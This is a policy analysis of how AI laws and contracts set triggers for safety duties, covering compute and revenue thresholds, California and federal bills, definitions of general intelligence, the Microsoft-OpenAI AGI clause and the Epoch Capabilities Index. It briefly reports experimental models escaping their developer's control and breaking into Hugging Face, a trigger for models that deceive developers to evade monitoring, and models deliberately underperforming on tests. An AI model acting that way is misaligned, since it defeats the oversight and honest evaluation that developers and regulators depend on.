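| EU AI Act (2024), with its code of practice (2025) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
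| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Weapons help for non-experts; powerful cyberattacks; evasion of human control |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; grave crimes by a poorly supervised model; comparable harms |
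| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Weapons help; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above a revenue floor | Largely as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above a revenue floor | Largely as in California |

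### The first year of SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the AI legislation database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislatures may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers could use in later laws.

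A good deal of evidence appeared that year, but it isn't clear how much of it was due to the law. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introducing a bill to strengthen SB 53, says it is "unclear" whether this or any other incident in the past year met the threshold for a report to the government. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents.

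OpenAI is surely big enough for the law to cover, so the doubt is about what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, points out that most of the state triggers require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. A break-in that copies files and hurts nobody doesn't obviously count. Another trigger covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, and it might or might not apply. A narrow list of harms can therefore leave a government uninformed about the kind of event it passed the law to learn about, even when the compute threshold covers the right company.

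Others object that disclosure is not enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, notes that SB 53 does not require a company to act if it finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use. California has had to use other means. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its testing, and that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53.

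### The federal bills of 2026

Congress started from the state laws. On June 4, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support it after the announcement of what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do in cybersecurity. Although a specific danger prompted her support, the draft kept the general filter of 10^26 operations.

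The draft dropped the words "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that all three state laws contain those words. Under the state wording, a model that contributed to thirty separate attacks with three deaths each wouldn't have caused a catastrophe. The draft also added an exemption from even the basic duties for any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. This was meant to help small firms, but it would also have exempted a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet.

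Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the bill's three tiers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents from the day it passes that threshold. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The third tier, which covers about five companies, requires developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment.

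*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were competing by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model's release; and a draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also let a federal agency hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. The first kind of limit covers capabilities as a whole and doesn't mention weapons or hacking, so it's closer to a rule on general capability than anything in the state laws. With the second kind, the agency could limit compute instead.

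Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, with a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

### What SB 27 would measure

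California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. According to *RTFB*, a blogger's close reading (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Developers would also have to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face within 24 hours. The strongest duties would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

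SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more unusual because it targets the speed of AI progress. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a statement from Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, saying it would create "a mechanism to pace AI development when capabilities outpace safety". That sounds like a limit on general capability, so it matters what the state would measure.

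The two limits that would start in April 2027 are based on compute and time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that both apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. One limit caps the percentage of its computing power that such a company may use for that research. The other requires the company to wait for some time after a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) last changed before using the model to automate AI research, though it could sell access to the model and test it during the wait. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now. An official could enforce either limit without knowing how intelligent the model was.

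From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could go further and limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads this as potentially allowing full speed limits, and even absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. For that the state would need some measure of capability. It could draw on the companies' public reports, which would cover what their frontier models can do, how they divide their computing power, and surveys asking employees, among other things, how much AI speeds up their work. None of these is a general-capability index. The office could build one from test results, or it could use the surveys or compute instead. The choice would greatly affect which companies had to slow down, because a company's test scores could improve quickly while its compute barely grew.

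Compute is harder to measure reliably under SB 27 than under earlier laws. Those laws use the total for one training run, which is fairly hard to fudge. SB 27 caps the share of compute used for research, so the result also depends on which work a company labels as research. Lifland and colleagues point out that each developer could choose its own counting method and assign its chips to make its research share look as small as possible. Independent checks of the figures wouldn't begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

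### Why legislators like narrow triggers

One legal reason for narrow triggers is that American courts can strike down vague laws. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court held that laws must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer that defied an order to suspend a model could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. Judges are generally stricter about vagueness when a law carries criminal penalties, and people should not go to prison for misjudging whether a model was generally intelligent.

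Fair notice is a reason to use a definite number, but a score of 80 on a published test would be as definite as an amount of compute. Compute's advantage, as Heim and Koessler noted, is that a company can estimate it before training starts. This matters most for laws like SB 1047, whose duties began before training. For duties that begin at release, a legislature could use test scores instead if it trusted them.

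Legislators have also wanted their bills to cover few firms. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test to SB 53, at first $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". SB 27 is narrower still, and Becker told reporters that it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, according to Focal News. Revenue and compute thresholds are both convenient for this purpose because a legislator can look at a list of companies and see roughly which ones would be covered. This is a political advantage and does not indicate which models are dangerous.

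One reason concerns the power of the state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the government should be able to block the release of an AI model, as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. His own company's products would be among those affected. He would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold and limit the blocking power to four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also calls for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

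Amodei doesn't defend the limit at length, but it's easy to construct an argument for it. A leading company's newest model will usually be the most generally capable model available, or close to it. A government that could block models for being too intelligent could therefore delay almost any important release, including one from a company whose owners had annoyed the president. If officials had to show that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, they would need evidence of that help, which a court could examine. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei warns that giving a state too much power leads to tyranny and that AI could make the problem far worse, so a broad licensing power would fit badly with his other views.

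The FRONTIER Act has more detailed restraints of this kind. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that, under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would need a new finding. The government would carry the burden of proof at an expedited hearing. SB 27 may have similar restraints, since Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that limits set by the state would require formal findings and a review of less burdensome options.

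A narrow trigger in one law has little effect, though, if officials can use another law. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. It didn't need a frontier-safety law to do that. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to address this problem, because it makes its suspension power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, confining one agency to four risks may encourage a government to act through another agency.

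The limit also leaves out other dangers. If a model turned out to be extraordinarily good at manipulating people, Amodei's regulator couldn't block it on that ground, even though the EU's code already names harmful manipulation. Amodei proposes legislating for the dangers that are visible now and preparing to move faster later. He writes that the form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and that a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing what mattered most. He accepts that much more aggressive rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. How well this works depends on whether legislatures can add to the list in time, and Amodei himself complains about how slow they are. His fourth risk, automated AI research, may help a little, because it requires such broad abilities that a model caught by that category would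 probably be very capable in general.

### Is 10^25 too low or too high?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the Trump administration in 2025 as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, in which he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

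Rough arithmetic supports him. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about nine million chip-hours on A100s at full speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $18 million, and perhaps twice as much in practice, because training runs fall well short of full speed. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the cost of reaching a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls every year as computing power gets cheaper.

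The usual reply is to add a test based on money. AB 1 uses the same 10^25 threshold, but reserves embedded evaluators and its other heavy duties for companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 27 sets its cutoff at $1 billion. A start-up that had spent $40 million on its one big model would avoid both bills' main duties. It would still have AB 1's basic duties, so Sacks's complaint partly holds, but "most of Silicon Valley" looks like an exaggeration for a law of this kind. A spending threshold also doesn't fall as chips get cheaper. Sacks would have a better case against a bill that based heavy duties on compute alone.

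Governments could also change their thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and under the draft Great American AI Act, a federal official would recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed the compute threshold to be raised but not lowered, which would suit Sacks, while the Canary Institute asked for the reverse.

Its reason was presumably the same concern that leads Lifland and colleagues to think 10^25 FLOP is too high for SB 27's purposes. They argue that training methods improve so quickly that a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use after a waiting period of several months. The company could avoid the wait by doing its AI research with small new models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the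 exemption for models below the threshold. This needn't add duties for start-ups, provided the $1 billion spending test stayed in place and no longer depended on how much compute went into each model.

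## Theory: whether general intelligence can be defined well enough to serve as a trigger

A company can only obey a rule that it can apply to its own model. For general intelligence, somebody would have to write down what it is and how to measure it, and researchers have made several serious attempts. But a definition can be good science and still make a poor trigger for safety duties. A good trigger would meet six demands:

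- The definition is clear enough that two competent people would agree on whether a given model meets it.
- A measure exists, so somebody could run the test today.
- The result arrives before the harm does, with time left to act on it.
- Crossing the threshold makes a particular harm more likely.
- Crossing it also points to a particular safeguard.
- The result is hard to game and hard to dispute.

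Few rules in any field do all this. A speed limit comes close. A ban on reckless driving doesn't, yet many countries have both.

### A formula for intelligence

The most exact definition is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, then wrote a formula for how well an agent does across every environment that a computer could simulate:

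$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, a program or anything else that acts and receives rewards. Each μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

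The factor 2^(-K) gives simpler environments more weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, and an agent's expected reward was 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other. Its score would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 0.4 = 0.225, with 0.2 of that coming from the simpler environment.

Nobody can calculate the real score. To find K for an environment, a searcher could try every program in order of length until one reproduced the environment. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will stop. A shorter program might still be running when the search ends, so the searcher could never be sure the one found was the shortest. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation of the measure, and faster computers won't remove it.

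One can approximate the measure, for instance by using a smaller set of environments, such as games. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts this because the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. But any approximation involves choices that a developer could contest. One is the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it's written in. Changing the language changes every K by at most a constant, which mathematicians can usually ignore. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this problem and also objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less,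 although almost all environments are more complex than that.

The formula therefore defines intelligence clearly, once everyone has agreed on a reference machine, but it does not provide a way to measure it. Even if a regulator could calculate an agent's score perfectly, they would not know whether the agent could help make a pathogen.

### Learning speed and human percentiles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at a particular task by using enough data and computation. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His formal version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. In practice, he measures intelligence with puzzles in which the solver must work out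 a rule for transforming coloured grids from a few examples.

A safety threshold on learning efficiency could miss a dangerous model. Suppose a developer trained a model on every virology paper ever published, and it could then guide a novice through growing a virus. Because the model learned this very inefficiently, its score might be low, but the novice would get the same help. Chollet's definition is still relevant to dangers that no company has listed, because a model that learns unfamiliar skills quickly might learn a harmful one that testers never thought to check. But measuring efficiency requires knowing what the model has already seen, which outsiders rarely know. A developer could also raise the model's score by generating thousands of similar puzzles and training on them.

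Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares models with people. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better performance than every human. The scale also rates narrow systems, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent.

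These levels are easy to understand but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what "most tasks" means. If a model beat the median skilled adult on 52 tasks out of 100, removing five of its successes from the list would leave it with 47 out of 95, less than half, and lower its level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scheme for treating a system as either narrow or general and propose five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" category between narrow and general.

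*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out criteria for settling disputes about AGI, rates the Levels highly for treating generality explicitly. But it finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also notes that revising the levels and choosing benchmarks follow no fixed procedure and remain tied to the company that wrote the framework.

Google DeepMind has since tried to supply the missing measurements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It says that existing efforts, including Chollet's, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and that these gaps make it harder for policymakers to govern AI well. The company acknowledged this three years after publishing its own ladder.

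OpenAI had a different scale. Fortune (2024) described five levels, the last being AI that can do the work of an organisation. Google DeepMind's scale has no such level. A law that required extra safeguards at "level 4" would mean different things for the two companies.

### One score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, could be more useful to a regulator because it includes tests and a score from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of data on how people's results on different tests correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those.

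Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total. Their published scores for two OpenAI models were:

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 4 | 4 |
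| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

This definition meets the demand for a measure better than any earlier one, but its weak point is how it combines ten scores into a total. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the scores equally to prioritise breadth, which is a reasonable choice but not a finding about intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a model scoring 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would still earn nine points for speed, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the use of an ordinary average. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5's zero for storage would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

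The choice of abilities matters just as much. The psychologists' list had sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A chatbot with perfect scores for reasoning but no body would get 0.5 out of 1. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have a good scientific argument for whichever formula kept its model's score low enough.

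The score is also a poor guide to danger. None of the ten abilities is hacking or virology, though a knowledge test might touch on both. A model that forgot everything between conversations could never reach 100%, but it could still guide someone through a laboratory protocol within a single conversation. A developer could probably raise a model's memory score by attaching a searchable file of notes. Reynolds says current models use such aids to "fake persistence".

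A trigger needs a result for each new model, ideally before release. By November 2026, the strongest models were far ahead of GPT-5, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from that month, still used scores from the 2025 table. A regulator could get current scores by requiring developers to run the tests.

Some newer scales avoid the single total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, by the model's worst result in that family. A model must pass a threshold in every family to reach a level. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also sets numerical conditions. For example, a "self-improving" AI must improve measurably for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain. Self-improvement is central to both scales, so their upper levels would measure something close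 to what the companies already fear from AI research automation. The separate scores are also an advantage, but a regulator moves further from a threshold on general intelligence as it relies on them more.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores on four tests. Model A scores 90 on growing viruses, 20 on breaking into computers, 60 on mathematics and 70 on translation. Model B scores 20 on growing viruses and 90 on breaking into computers, with the same scores as A on the other two tests. Both models average 60.

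Model A's developer should probably block detailed questions about pathogens and check the credentials of biologists who need answers. Blocking requests about software flaws would do very little, since the model is bad at finding them. Model B's developer should give maintainers of important software early access, so they can fix flaws before criminals find them, and keep the model off the live internet during tests. Filtering virology questions on Model B would prevent almost no harm and would frustrate students.

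A threshold of 65 would miss both models, while a threshold of 55 would cover both without indicating which safeguards each one needs. The regulator could lower the threshold and require every safeguard for every model above it, but then biologists using model B and security researchers using model A would each face restrictions because of a danger in the other model. The need to match safeguards to dangers seems to me the best theoretical reason for naming particular dangers, because it would remain even if researchers agreed on a perfect definition of general intelligence.

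The comparison between A and B has two limits. First, real models may not differ so sharply, and if dangerous abilities always rose together, the average would be much more informative. Second, some safeguards don't depend on the specific danger. Protecting the weights from theft and monitoring what the models do inside the company make sense for both A and B. OpenAI's rule for models "of Sol capability or higher" works this way.

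### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The one well-documented contract that used AGI as a trigger concerned money and intellectual property. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly identical to the wording in OpenAI's charter.

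A lawyer could dispute almost every part of this definition. "Most" might mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and a system might outperform a person by doing better work or by doing slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives weren't very worried in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

OpenAI left the decision about whether it had reached AGI to the six directors of its non-profit board, VentureBeat reported in November 2023. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the publication that this was "unusual" but that he saw no legal obstacle. Days later, four of those directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned with a new board. According to GeekWire's account of the court filings, Microsoft's leaders vetted possible directors by text message, and its technology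 chief answered one suggestion with "Strong strong no." Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, therefore had some influence over who could make it.

OpenAI and Microsoft later used a profit figure to define AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans. Past profits can be audited, but deciding whether a system is able to generate future profits requires a forecast. The definition would also be unsuitable as a safety threshold, because a model that could design pathogens but sold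 badly wouldn't count.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Much less would now depend on such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, although its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until the panel verified AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing neither the panel's criteria nor its members. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

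The same agreement used other triggers for other purposes. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, compute thresholds would apply to its models. OpenAI could release models for free download if they met "requisite capability criteria". Two companies with good reason to be precise therefore used the same kinds of measure as governments, alongside the AGI clause.

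In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for recognising AGI were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 apparently removed the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ends in 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in force.

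This history supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, so nobody knows how a dispute would have gone. Musk's trial didn't test the definition either, because the judge treated the case as one about broken promises and told the jury that it wasn't "a technical case", The Information reported. The companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

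The contract also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since that would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, whereas a developer facing extra safety duties would want to declare it late or never. And a contract needs no link between AGI and harm, because it only divides money and rights. But a safety rule would share the problem of who decides whether AGI has been reached. The parties relied first on a board's decision, then on a profit figure, then on a panel, and finally on dates and a cap on payments, which don't require anyone to recognise AGI.

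### What a rough trigger could still do

Defenders of a general-intelligence trigger can reply that many laws use vague standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and American drug law requires medicines to be safe without setting a numerical threshold. Criminal laws can be somewhat vague too. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, which bans restraints of trade without listing them. Justice Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on judging a matter of degree correctly. So *Grayned*, the case on fair notice, doesn't rule out a standard based on general intelligence.

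I think this reply is right about the law but too optimistic about how soon such a standard would work. "Reasonable care" has a fairly stable meaning because courts have applied it to so many accidents. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator might make only a few decisions a year while the technology kept changing. An expert panel could build up a body of decisions if it published its reasons, but the 2025 panel had no evident duty to do so.

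A rough measure is easier to defend as a filter, where catching a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary examination. A threshold of 50% on the ten-ability score would have caught GPT-5 but not GPT-4, which seems sensible. It would also catch a capable model trained with unusually little compute. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of frontier-defining models before release, partly because their capabilities may be new and their risks less understood. That is a good reason for a broad filter. For prohibitions, Microsoft focuses instead on "the most dangerous AI capabilities".

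Thresholds on dangerous capabilities also fail some of the six demands:

| Demand | Ten-ability score | Dangerous-capability threshold | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Partly, with debatable weights | Partly, since "meaningful help" needs judgement | Mostly |
| Existing measure | Yes | For some dangers, often through harmless substitute tasks | Yes |
| Result before harm | After training | After training | Before training |
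| Link to a particular harm | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Link to a particular safeguard | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Resistance to gaming and dispute | Weak | Weak | Fairly strong |

OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model "significantly" increases an existing danger, and reasonable people could disagree about that as easily as about "most economically valuable work". Testers can't ethically ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they use substitutes and then argue about what the results mean. A developer can get a reassuring result by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Companies therefore can't claim that dangerous capabilities are easy to measure, and the stronger justification for listing them is that a positive result identifies a harm and the safeguards against it.

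But requiring a link to a particular harm is a somewhat unfair test of a general intelligence trigger, because the main reason to want one is to prepare for harms that nobody has described. A regulator who took unknown dangers seriously could drop this requirement for one tier of duties and use a general score to trigger only safeguards that work without knowing the specific danger, such as secure storage of the weights, isolated test environments and access for outside evaluators. This tier would still miss a model with modest general ability and one very dangerous skill, so its value depends on how often such models appear.

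## Statistical studies: whether one general score predicts dangerous abilities

Hundreds of models have now taken many of the same tests, so researchers can use statistics to help estimate how often a model combines modest overall ability with one very dangerous skill. If the models that did best on ordinary tests were always the best at hacking and virology too, one general score would be enough to identify the dangerous ones.

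The best-known score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests.

### How the index works

A plain average of test scores would be unfair to models that took harder tests. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. One solution is item response theory, which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The ECI applies this to AI models and treats each benchmark as one big question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

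$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the capability of model m (its ECI), D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected score is 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97) and 59% on WeirdML. A model at 140 should get 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty very well, but it is little use for comparing two models far above it, since both would score nearly 100%.

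Different tests can share a scale because some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, while a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are. The old model's other score then shows how much easier the easy test is, and the new model's shows how much harder the hard one is. A computer estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, looking for the values that best reproduce the actual scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had taken every test.

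The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the index. It calculates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark, where the original method looked only for the single best set of values. On its *Publications* page, Epoch AI says it made the change to get "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and to compare models directly. A model's published ECI is now the average of its range, with a 90% interval around it. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it uses no information about release dates,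 companies or training compute. A regulator would need the 90% intervals. If the threshold were 160 and a model's interval ran from 157 to 164, its developer could fairly say that nobody knew whether the model had crossed it.

The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would do. It did fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors followed a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while on GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

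### One common factor or several

The psychologists' theory behind the ten-ability score has a general factor at the top, often called *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not to having many abilities. His preliminary results, from 39 models and 14 benchmarks, show strong positive correlations of this kind.

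Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. The share of variance that this first component explains depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For example, twelve tests with correlations of 0.79 would give 81%. A related method, factor analysis, separates the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each, so some of its percentages refer only to the shared variance.

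Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor, which they called Artificial General Ability, that had an average correlation of 0.81 with the individual tests, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Yangjun Ruan and co-authors used principal components to map capabilities. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how they used this map to predict other results, including performance on tasks in which a model takes a series of actions.

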